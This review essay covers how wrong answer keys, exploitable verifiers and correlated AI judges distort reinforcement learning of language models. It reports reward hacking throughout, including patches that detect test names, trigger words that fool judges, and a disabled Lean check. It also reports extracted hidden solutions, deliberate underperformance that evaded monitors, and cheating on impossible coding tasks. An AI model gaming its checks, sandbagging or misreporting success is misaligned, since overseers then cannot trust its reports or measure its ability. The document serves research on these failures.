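An error in an answer key does not average out, because the problem has the same wrong key every time. Suppose the answer to a problem is 15 but the key says 12. Every correct attempt earns 0, so b is 1 for this problem. If 40 per cent of the incorrect attempts arrive at 12, a is 0.4 and J is −0.4, so further passes teach the wrong answer more thoroughly. A judge who flips 30 per cent of grades at random has a J of 0.4 on every problem, whereas a key with 30 per cent of its entries wrong has a J of 1 on most problems and a J of zero or less on the rest.

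In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined a 2025 study in which Shao and colleagues reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answers came within 5 per cent of one trained on right answers. Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checking software had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and manual inspection of samples to remove 16.4 per cent of the data, leaving 12,769 problems with keys that really were wrong.

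They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on these keys. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, it scored 9 points lower than the same model trained on correct keys, and on competition problems it scored 8.5 to 10 points lower. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting a final answer in a box.

With one attempt per problem, the model trained on wrong answer keys still did slightly better than the untrained model, although the correct answer had never earned a reward. Learning to box its answers would explain this. With several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model. The wrong keys were easy to learn because the same model had made these mistakes earlier. Its average reward during training was 149 per cent higher than with correct keys, so a developer who looked only at the reward would have preferred the wrong keys.

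Keys chosen at random, such as an arbitrary whole number up to 1,000, lowered the model's accuracy even more, to between 6.7 and 27.8 per cent below its level before training. The simple theory does not explain this well. Almost no attempt matches a random number, so a is close to 0, b is close to 1 and J is about 0, which means accuracy should drift rather than fall sharply.

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of errors that people had made. They used BIRD, a dataset for training models to turn English questions into database queries. They checked 600 of its training examples by hand and corrected 372, or 62 per cent. Five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, were 5.7 to 12.1 per cent less accurate after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones.

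### Why some models resist

Wrong answer keys harm some models more than others. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared the Qwen models with Meta's Llama models on mathematics, science and puzzles about graphs. They trained each model on up to 2,048 problems that it could solve sometimes but not always, and replaced a share of the keys with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30 per cent of keys wrong, most models did nearly as well as with correct keys. Qwen kept most of its gains in mathematics and science even when 70 per cent were wrong. Once half were wrong, Llama got worse in both subjects and Qwen got worse on the graph puzzles, which resemble little in its earlier training.

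Llama's training reward in mathematics rose almost equally fast whatever share of the answer keys was wrong, which suggests that it was memorising answers. A model can memorise any key, but it can't easily reason its way to a wrong one, because no sound method leads there. Rahman and colleagues had another AI model check whether the steps in each solution supported its final answer, a property they call reasoning faithfulness. Llama's steps often did not, even when the answer was correct.

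They tested this explanation by changing Llama before the reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on 43,500 problems with full worked reasoning. This version could then improve with 70 per cent of the answer keys wrong, which the standard version could not. Training on the worked reasoning alone was not enough at this level of noise. This is fairly good evidence that a model's earlier training affects its tolerance of wrong keys, though an AI judge measured faithfulness, and people checked its judgements only on a small scale.

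### How far the findings conflict

The papers' verdicts of "good enough" and "destructive" mostly concern different amounts and kinds of error. "Good enough" refers to losses of about two points when up to 30 per cent of grades are flipped afresh on each pass, while "destructive" refers mainly to keys that are entirely wrong, or wrong in more than half of their entries. When Zhu and Kang made only 10 per cent of the keys wrong, the loss was about 1.5 points, close to what Plesner and colleagues saw.

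Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, similarly conclude from a survey of 58 studies that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. They also report that models differ widely under the same noise. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions were flipped, compared with 75.9 per cent with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 per cent, where J is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. The training setup also matters. In another study in the survey, restoring clipping, which limits how far one update can move the model, raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points.

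Zhu and Kang found no safe level of wrong answer keys, while Rahman and colleagues found little harm when up to 30 per cent of keys were wrong. Both teams trained Qwen's mathematical models and took the wrong keys from the models' own mistakes. They used different problems and model sizes, which may explain the disagreement. Rahman and colleagues' "close to clean" may also cover losses that Zhu and Kang would count as harm. Nobody seems to have compared the two setups directly.

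### Wrong grades from expert keys

Experts also write wrong answer keys, and the way developers select questions can raise the share of wrong keys in a test. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of about 2,500 very difficult questions, mostly in mathematics and the sciences. Subject experts wrote the questions, the organisers rejected any that existing models could answer, and reviewers checked the rest in two stages.

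In 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for science, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that it used independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. Published research directly contradicted about 30 per cent of the official answers and supported about half, while the remaining fifth depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. An answer that contradicts the literature is not always wrong, but an error rate near 30 per cent is high for an answer key written by experts.

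Ríos blames the rule for selecting questions, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how large its effect could be. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong key, and models can answer 80 per cent of the others. The filter removes the 760 good questions that models can answer and leaves 190. It removes almost none of the 50 with wrong keys, because a model that gives the true answer to one of them is marked wrong. The share of questions with wrong keys therefore rises from 5 per cent to 21 per cent. The same would happen to any training set whose developers kept only the problems that models got "wrong".

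Humanity's Last Exam is used to test models, not to train them, so its errors mainly distort scores. A model that always agreed with the literature would be marked wrong on nearly a third of these questions. If a developer trained a model on a key like this, J would be zero or negative on the questions where the key contradicts the literature, and training would reward the model for learning the experts' mistakes.

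Grades can be wrong even when the answer key is correct, because a program still has to compare the model's answer with the key. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no incorrect ones, giving a J of about 0.90. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of incorrect ones, giving a J of about 0.50. When the model's answer is code, the usual problem is too few tests. The original tests for the exercises that Plesner and colleagues used accept some programs that a larger set of tests rejects, so even their "clean" grades contained a few errors.

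J can also fall as the model being judged improves. In one study in the survey, a judge without an answer key correctly rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent of those from a stronger one. At the resulting false positive rate of 83 per cent, J is negative if the judge rejects more than 17 per cent of correct answers. The same study found a false negative rate of 49 per cent on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 per cent on the easiest. A developer who measured J only once, on a problem of average difficulty, could miss both effects.

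### Choosing between judges

If J varies between judges and between tasks, an obvious remedy is to give each task to the judge who is best at it. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, formalised this for training on human comparisons. They multiply the scores in the usual preference formula by a number β, which depends on both the judge and the pair being compared:

P(judge prefers A to B) = exp(β · r(A)) / (exp(β · r(A)) + exp(β · r(B)))

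When β is 0, the judge picks between the options at random, and when β is large, the judge nearly always picks the better one. The expertise problem is how to choose judges and comparisons well without knowing β.

They tested the value of this knowledge with four simulated judges, each an expert on a different part of the task. A simulated walking robot earned an average reward of 259 when a random judge made each comparison and 890 when the most expert judge did. On a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, the reward rose from 396 to 756, though results varied widely between the five runs. Choosing judges could not help with comparisons that fell outside every judge's expertise, but asking more often for comparisons between similar behaviours sometimes helped.

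The gains are an upper limit, because the researchers set β themselves and so knew its exact value. Their judges were also never worse than a coin toss, so the experiment did not test negative values of J.

Developers can also combine judges. If three judges each have a = b = 0.3 and make their errors independently, a majority vote is wrong 21.6 per cent of the time, and J rises from 0.40 to 0.57. Weighting the votes works better when some judges are more accurate than others. The best weight for an independent judge whose false positive and false negative rates both equal e is log((1 − e)/e). With these weights, one judge who errs 10 per cent of the time can outvote five who err 40 per cent of the time. But voting can't correct for judges who are misleading on average. Three judges who each find wrong proofs slightly more convincing than correct ones, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, have a joint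 J of about −0.15, worse than the −0.1 each has alone.

A judge who is known to be misleading is more useful than one who is uninformative. Reversing every verdict of a judge with a J of −0.1 gives a J of +0.1, but no treatment of the verdicts can extract information from a judge with a J of 0.

The assumption that errors are independent is the one most likely to fail. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI models, used as judges, were worth only about two independent votes because they tended to make the same mistakes. Knowing the overall error rate does not correct the wrong keys either. Zhu and Kang tried a correction for noisy rewards and gave it the true error rates. With half the keys wrong, it brought no consistent improvement, because it adjusts for how often keys are wrong without identifying which ones.

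All of these repairs require an estimate of each judge's J, which takes outputs already known to be correct or incorrect. For a judge who is close to guessing, 200 correct and 200 incorrect outputs would be enough to estimate J only to within about 0.1, which barely separates a slightly helpful judge from a useless one. Nobody can collect such a sample for a task that is too hard for anyone to check, and a J measured on easier tasks may be too high.

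## Errors a model can learn to exploit

A model cannot learn to exploit a random error, because nothing it writes makes the error more or less likely. A systematic error depends on some feature of the output, such as a word or a format, and training can make that feature more common. If the feature leads the judge to accept wrong answers, the false positive rate rises during training, and a value of J measured at the start no longer applies. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

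### One wrong rule in an arithmetic test

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The models could solve about a fifth of the problems at the start. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four attempts at each problem. The researchers separately scored the answers using the verifier without the planted errors, so they could compare true success with the reward the model received.

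They planted different errors in separate runs. The table shows the share of 500 new problems that each model solved in one attempt after training.

| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a certain formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
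| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives did little damage, because the models learned to avoid whatever caused them. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo confused the language detector by repeating English words. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual.

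The last two rules in the table differ only in the word that triggers acceptance. Under the first of these, the models learned to open with "Certainly!" and then did the sum, mostly correctly. Once nearly every attempt contained the word and earned the full reward, attempts in the same group no longer differed in reward, and learning stopped with many of the sums still wrong.

Under the "python" rule, the models began to write lines of Python code followed by an invented output, rather than only inserting the word. They gave −33.054 as the answer to the sum above, when the correct answer is 79.637. Qwen ended up far worse than before training. The false positive rate had been very low at the start, so J was close to 1, and the theory for random errors would have predicted only a slight delay.

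The same pattern appeared with three different random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. But when the researchers used the "python" rule on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, the model never wrote the word and learned almost normally. A developer therefore can't call a verifier safe or unsafe without knowing which model will train on it.

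### Why one trigger ruins a model and another does not

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage, C. It measures how much better or worse than average the outputs containing the trigger are, according to the true verdicts. They calculate the scores within each group of attempts, as in training.

Suppose a fifth of the attempts at each problem are correct. The standard deviation is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, so a correct attempt scores (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = +2 and an incorrect one scores (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. If a share q of the outputs containing the trigger is correct, then

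C = 2q − 0.5(1 − q) = 2.5q − 0.5

C is 0 when those outputs are correct as often as any others. If C is −0.13, about 15 per cent of them are correct instead of 20, so a trigger with a clearly negative C may not look suspicious.

The researchers then did 51 training runs, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Each phrase appeared in 5 to 15 per cent of the model's outputs before training. They give figures for four of the phrases. The J column adds a rough estimate that assumes, as above, that a fifth of attempts are correct.

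| Trigger phrase | C | Share of outputs at start | C × share | J at start | True reward at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | +0.011 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | +0.033 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 0.86 | 0.02 |

Gupta and Joshi summarise the finding as a rule that accuracy falls as the product of the trigger's conditional advantage and its initial frequency rises. These four phrases don't fit that rule well, since "to the result" has the largest product but "reason step by" did far more harm. Egashira and colleagues name the two factors without multiplying them, and it seems better to keep them separate.

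A positive C means the phrase tends to accompany correct work. As the model improves, the phrase also becomes more common, until every output earns the reward and learning stops. This happens even if the phrase is rare at first.

With a negative C, the phrase competes with correct work, so its starting frequency matters much more. For "reason step by", about 13 per cent of the first outputs earned the reward by containing the phrase, and about another 18 per cent by being correct without it. Roughly two in five rewarded outputs therefore contained the phrase, and most of those were wrong. The model ended up copying its instructions repeatedly and never gave an answer. For "let me verify", fewer than a quarter of the rewarded outputs contained the phrase, and the model dropped it and learned the arithmetic. The point at which the outcome changes could depend on the task, and the experiment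 covered only one task and one model, with a single run per phrase.

How reliably a trigger earns a reward also matters. When "python" earned an undeserved reward only 80 per cent of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50 per cent, the models stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally. Making a rule stricter can also do harm. Halving the range of the rule that accepts near misses, so that it accepted only answers that were too high or only those that were too low, removed many of the false positives but gave worse results, especially for OLMo. This was probably because the model learned to aim to one side of the right answer.

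### Judges that accept a colon

Some language models used as judges accept responses that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) noticed this when one of their training runs collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was given the correct answer and only had to say whether the model's answer matched it. It kept accepting the model's outputs even after they shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, most of them consisting only of an opening phrase such as "Thought process:".

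The researchers then gave ten such empty responses to various judges. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted a single colon as the solution to 91 per cent of them. OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted the colon for 24 per cent and "Let's solve this problem step by step." for 54 per cent. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the colon for 54 per cent. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better.

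The usual test of a judge, which compares its verdicts with those of human experts on ordinary answers, would not have revealed the problem. On 500 such answers, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o agreed with the experts almost perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Ordinary answers rarely consist of just a colon, so these results are little evidence of how a judge will treat one that does. A model in training produces many unusual outputs, and any that the judge accepts become more common.

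Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts did not reliably help. It reduced the average rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty responses from 67 to 51 per cent, but raised the rate for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 13 to 40 per cent. Hiding the question and showing the judge only the response and the correct answer worked much better on mathematics. It reduced Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate on GSM8K from 88 per cent to zero. But this method requires a correct answer to compare with, and a judge often cannot assess a response to a general question without seeing the question.

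Zhao and colleagues also trained new judges on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 model solutions that they had cut off after the first sentence and labelled as wrong. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the ten empty responses 0.1 per cent of the time on average, although it had not seen any of them in training. They did not train a model against the new judge. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li and colleagues that tested this kind of repair during training. The repair prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused, but a fresh search still found tokens that fooled the repaired judges in 9 to 31 per cent of cases.

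### Tests that pass wrong code

Unit tests check only the cases that somebody thought of, so wrong code can pass them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often this happens on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real bug reports. For each task, an AI model tried to write a patch (a change to the code) that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran the patches that passed alongside the reference fix to see whether they behaved differently.

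Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4 per cent of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8 per cent. A patch can differ from the reference fix and still be acceptable, and counting only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions lowers the rates to 8.2 and 21.8 per cent. The attackers also saw part of the reference fix, which a model in training would not. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32 per cent of the tasks. An earlier version of the audit reported a rate of nearly 29 per cent for Sonnet 4, but on three of the 14 tasks it counted, the supposedly wrong patch was the correct fix. One patch in the audit looked for the names of the test functions and behaved differently only when they were running.

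An attack shows what a set of tests would permit, but a model in training may never find the same trick. Rajan therefore looked at solutions that had already been used to train a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. The developers had kept each solution because it passed its tests. Rajan could compare 873 of them with the reference fix, and 169 behaved differently from it on a case that the bug report described. An AI reviewer judged 60 of those 169 to be wrong, which is 6.9 per cent of the 873. In one, the code recognised the random numbers that the test used and looked up the expected answers in a table. Other AI reviewers mostly agreed with the judgements, but no person checked them.

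Such cases were rarer among the strongest models. On DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong patches among the 1,344 that had passed, although the strict procedure probably missed some.

Proof checkers are harder, but not impossible, to exploit. In one task in the audit, the AI attacker switched off the check that makes Lean reliable, and the task then accepted a Lean proof. Even a sound checker certifies only the formal statement, which may not be the theorem people intended.

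### Why more judges add little

An obvious defence is to use several judges, in the hope that a trick which fools one will not fool the rest. But the nine AI judges mentioned earlier were worth only about two independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated this with a formula from survey statistics. If k judges are about equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is φ, the number of independent judges that would be worth as much is

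n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges count as nine if φ is 0 and as one if φ is 1. Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 judges. At the same correlation, five judges would count as 1.95, and even an unlimited number would count as only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

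The panel's majority was right on 72.0 per cent of the questions, and the best single judge on 71.8 per cent. If the judges had made their errors independently, the majority would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. Unanimous verdicts were wrong in 9 per cent of cases, but they would almost never have been wrong if the errors had been independent.

Using models from different companies did not solve the problem, since the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason first made their errors slightly more alike. Weighted voting helped very little, even when Kohli used the correct answers to choose the weights.

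These questions were about everyday language, and many had no clear answer, so the figure of two votes may not apply to mathematics or code. But the judges were worth only 2.7 votes even on questions where at least 80 per cent of the people agreed, and 2.0 on a separate test of choosing the better of two answers, some of them in mathematics and code. The problem may be worse in training than the average correlation implies, because a panel rejects tricks that work on only one or two judges but rewards the model for tricks that work on most of them.

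### A judge outpaced by the model it grades

A judge can also become less reliable when nobody is trying to fool it, because better models make mistakes that are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models grade one another's answers without access to the correct ones. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68 per cent of the wrong solutions to mathematics problems when they came from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 per cent when they came from the stronger Qwen3-32B. This is the drop mentioned earlier, and it compares two different models rather than one model as it improves during training.

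The weaker models' errors were often easy to see. A solution might contradict itself halfway through, for example. A strong model was more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there to a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues similarly found that human raters caught inconsistent arguments more easily than consistent ones. But Qwen3-32B had not trained against these judges, and its errors were harder to catch only because it did not make the obvious ones.

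The judges also became slightly better at accepting correct answers as the models they graded got stronger. J therefore probably stays above zero here, but it is at most 0.17 when Qwen2.5-72B grades the stronger model.

Using a better judge did not always help much. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to filter out wrong answers, and compared how much each improved the accuracy of the remaining answers. GPT-4o had a clear advantage when the answers came from weak models, but a much smaller one when they came from strong models, where neither judge helped much. On the hardest problems, the judges often worked out their own solution, got it wrong, and then rejected a correct answer because it disagreed with theirs.

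### From one curve to several outcomes

Researchers had studied this kind of failure in RLHF before RLVR became common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of the human judge. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model against one of the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell, a pattern called overoptimisation.

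The curves had a simple form. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the language model has moved from where it started. When the researchers generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score, the true score changed by

R = d(α − βd)

and with reinforcement learning it changed by

R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how much the proxy helps at first, and β describes how quickly it becomes misleading. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the first curve peaks at d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline. This suggested a practical rule of stopping optimisation before the peak.

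Later work on pass/fail verifiers makes that rule harder to apply. In the arithmetic experiment, "reason step by" and "to the result" began with similar frequencies and similar values of J, but one ended in collapse and the other in a plateau. "Let me verify" did almost no harm. No single pair of values for α and β would describe all three. The timing also varies. Gupta and Joshi report that the reward separated from true performance after about 450 steps in one study and began to do so at about step 250 in another. When a model could modify the program that graded it, its early attempts to cheat failed and became rarer, but then it tried again and succeeded. A developer who saw the early attempts fade might have concluded that the danger was over.

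The older picture is still partly right. In one run that Egashira and colleagues did with a different training algorithm, the model's performance stayed flat until about step 200 and then slowly declined. Some other plateaus may also turn into declines if training continues. Gupta and Joshi note that no one has developed a theory of exploitable errors comparable to the one for random errors.

### Structure and rate

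The arithmetic experiment strongly supports Gupta and Joshi's view that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. A rule that was almost never wrong at the start ruined a model's performance, while accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered the score by only a few points.

The claim also needs evidence that systematic errors can stay harmless when the model doesn't exploit them. The best case in the survey is Zhang's experiment with MBPP, a set of Python exercises whose original tests accepted some wrong programs. Training reward was about 8 points higher with these tests than with stricter ones, but accuracy on new problems differed by only 0.2 points. The share of undeserved rewards did not grow over 800 steps. This is reassuring, though the exercises were short and only about half of the programs that the stricter tests rejected were wrong. In another experiment,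 researchers planted eight biases in an AI judge. Models learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, but not the other two.

The error rate still matters. Rejecting half of correct answers at random left OLMo 13.5 points below the clean run, a larger drop than some of the systematic errors in the survey caused. The survey also cites a study in which judges that were at most 81 per cent accurate made a model worse than it was before training, while those that were at least 92 per cent accurate improved it. Accuracy therefore gives a rough idea of whether a judge is good enough, but an accurate judge can still have a trigger like "python".

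A more serious weakness is that the survey's claim can become circular. If "exploitable" means that a model exploited the error, it is no surprise that exploitable errors do more harm. The conditional advantage avoids this problem because researchers can measure it before training. But measuring it requires the true verdicts, and the evidence that it predicts the outcome comes mainly from the 51 runs on decimal sums. The wider evidence is also limited, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

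Whether an error stays harmless also depends on what the model has learned before. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which models could overwrite the tests that graded them. Two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone, and their true performance stopped improving. The researchers then trained six models on example solutions before reinforcement learning, and 1.2 per cent of those solutions contained such cheating. Two of the six, both from the Qwen family, began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. In the training data that Rajan audited, 6.9 per cent of the solutions were wrong fixes that had passed their tests. Many of these were probably mistakes rather than cheating, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 1.2 per cent, but training on such data may teach a model to look for weaknesses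 that it would otherwise have missed.

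## Doing less than one can: the Codex test with buggy prompts

A model that has learned to satisfy a weak judge may produce worse work than it is capable of. An appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) uses this gap between performance and ability to define misalignment. The paper introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code from GitHub and a precursor of the model behind the programming assistant GitHub Copilot.

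The usual definition of alignment depends on what a model intends, and it was unclear whether Codex intended anything. If it was trying to do something, it was probably trying to continue a text so that it resembled its training data, which isn't the same as trying to help. Chen and colleagues therefore expected Codex to follow confused code with more confused code, even if it could write better code.

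### The definition

Suppose the user would prefer output A and the model produces output B. By their definition, the model is misaligned if it

- is capable of producing A, and
- is capable of telling situations in which the user wants A from those in which the user wants B.

The ability can be latent, meaning the model has it but does not normally use it. Developers can show that it exists by rewording the prompt, by fine-tuning the model on far less data than its original training used, or by any other technique that brings out a skill without adding one. They can also show it indirectly, by finding that the model can do a second task that requires the ability.

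A model that meets these conditions is misaligned, but a model that doesn't meet them in any test could still be misaligned in a way that nobody has managed to bring out.

Developers can use the definition to distinguish unwillingness from inability without looking for intentions inside the model. For example, the small models that stopped solving sums under the "python" rule had kept the ability if a few correct examples restored their arithmetic, and had lost it if only long retraining did.

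### Three examples with bugs

The test used HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises written for the paper. Each exercise describes what a function should do, and unit tests check whether the model's version works. For 30 of the exercises, the researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a loop that stops one step early. One of these functions was supposed to list the planets between two named planets. It worked if the planet nearer the sun came first, but returned an empty list if it came second.

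They then gave Codex 158 exercises under different conditions. The task came after three other exercises with correct solutions, after three with buggy solutions, or with no examples. Some prompts also included an instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs.

Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. The instruction helped only a little. Codex also did significantly worse with no examples than with correct ones. This also counts as misalignment by the wording of the definition, since someone who supplies no examples still wants working code. That seems harsh, because three correct examples may give the model useful information about the task.

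Codex met the first condition, since its scores after correct examples showed that it could write better code. For the second, Chen and colleagues assumed that they could easily fine-tune Codex to detect the instruction, and concluded that it could tell when the user wanted correct code. The assumption is plausible because the instruction was a fixed line of text, but they did not test it.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" considers one other explanation, that the buggy examples were so unusual that they confused the model, which would make the failure one of competence. The paper calls this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub is full of poor code and the bugs were of common types. The gap also grows with model size, which points towards imitation. Rohin Shah, who discussed the paper in the Alignment Newsletter, suggests that larger models are better at picking up the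 connection between earlier bugs and later ones. But part of the growth may be arithmetic, because a small model that solves 3 per cent of the exercises can't lose more than three percentage points to buggy examples, while a better model can lose more.

Shah liked the experiment because Codex "knew" how to do what the user wanted but was not "motivated" to do it. A reader objected that Codex is a text predictor, so when it continues buggy code with more buggy code, it is doing what its developers trained it to do. Shah replied that what matters is whether the model solves the user's problem. A system trained on a badly chosen reward also does what its training encouraged, and people still call it misaligned. Shah's reply seems right for a definition meant to protect users. The objection is more useful for finding a remedy, because it implies that the fault lies in the training objective.

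Codex predates the routine training of coding models on human feedback. Chen and colleagues suggested such training as a possible remedy, so Codex's tendency to copy bugs is poor evidence about current models. The problems developers now report are mostly cheating on tests and false claims to have finished, and the same two conditions can be applied to both.

### When nobody can score the best work

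Unit tests showed how good Codex's code could be. Without them, the researchers could not have said that Codex wrote worse code after buggy prompts than it was able to write. For a proof or a research plan that nobody can evaluate, there may be no way to establish the first condition, that the model could have done better.

A model can also distort measurements of its own ability by cheating. METR, which tests AI models, estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time people need to do them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR's estimate for this OpenAI model ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. The model had exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, and METR considers none of the estimates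 reliable. Such cheating makes it hard to apply a definition of misalignment that requires measuring the model's ability first.

Developers can try to train the model until it shows what it can do. But the line between bringing out a skill and adding one is vague. A few hundred examples are unlikely to teach a model to program, whereas the 52 billion tokens of mathematical text that Rahman and colleagues gave to Llama probably taught it something new. A bigger problem is that fine-tuning needs good examples or a qualified judge. Chen and colleagues noted that most people find it very hard to write code without bugs, so developers might have to collect examples by filtering existing code with automatic checks. Developers would have neither examples nor a judge for a proof beyond the ability of every available mathematician.

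Testing a model indirectly, through a second task, avoids some of this difficulty because researchers can choose a task they know how to score. Suppose a model reliably finds errors that researchers have planted in other people's proofs. It can then presumably recognise similar errors in its own proofs, so if it leaves one in without comment, there is reason to suspect more than incompetence. This inference is weaker if the model's own errors are of a different kind, as they may well be in very difficult proofs.

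Researchers can also compare the model's work under different conditions, as the Codex experiment did. They can then check whether the work got worse without knowing how good it could have been. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did this for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card. It asked the model questions with known answers and gave it a reason to score below 50 per cent. The model still answered 99.6 per cent correctly, but in 52 per cent of these attempts it wrote that it might be in a test, sometimes naming the kind of test. It never did so when it had no reason to score low. The high score may therefore show only that the model recognised the situation.

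Comparisons also miss a model that holds back equally under every condition. Checking the model's written reasoning for signs of this may not help either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which researchers pushed the model to evade its monitors, and it underperformed on purpose without being caught. These tests don't show that the model does this by default.

### Tasks that cannot be done

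Testers who know the right response to a task in advance don't have to score the model's best work. The clearest example is an impossible task, because the only honest response is to say that it can't be done. Suppose one unit test requires a function to return 4 for a certain input, and another requires it to return 5 for the same input. A program that passes both must be cheating, perhaps by detecting which test is running, and the tester can tell without reading the code. By contrast, wrong code may pass ordinary unit tests without anyone noticing.

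Impossible tasks fit the two conditions well. Output A is now an admission that the task is impossible, which any current model can write, so the first condition holds. The second is harder to establish. If the model sincerely reports success because it has not noticed that the tests conflict, the failure is one of competence. Code written specially to get past the tests is better evidence that the model noticed the conflict than a false report is, since such code is hard to produce by accident. In general, though, establishing what the model knew is a separate problem.

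Anthropic (2025) included results on impossible coding tasks in its system card for Claude Opus 4, and later corrected the figures. By 2026 it was running these tests twice, once with ordinary instructions and once with a prompt telling the model not to cheat. The table combines figures from two online summaries of Anthropic's results, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* and *Reward Hacking*.

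| Model | Cheating with ordinary instructions | Cheating when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

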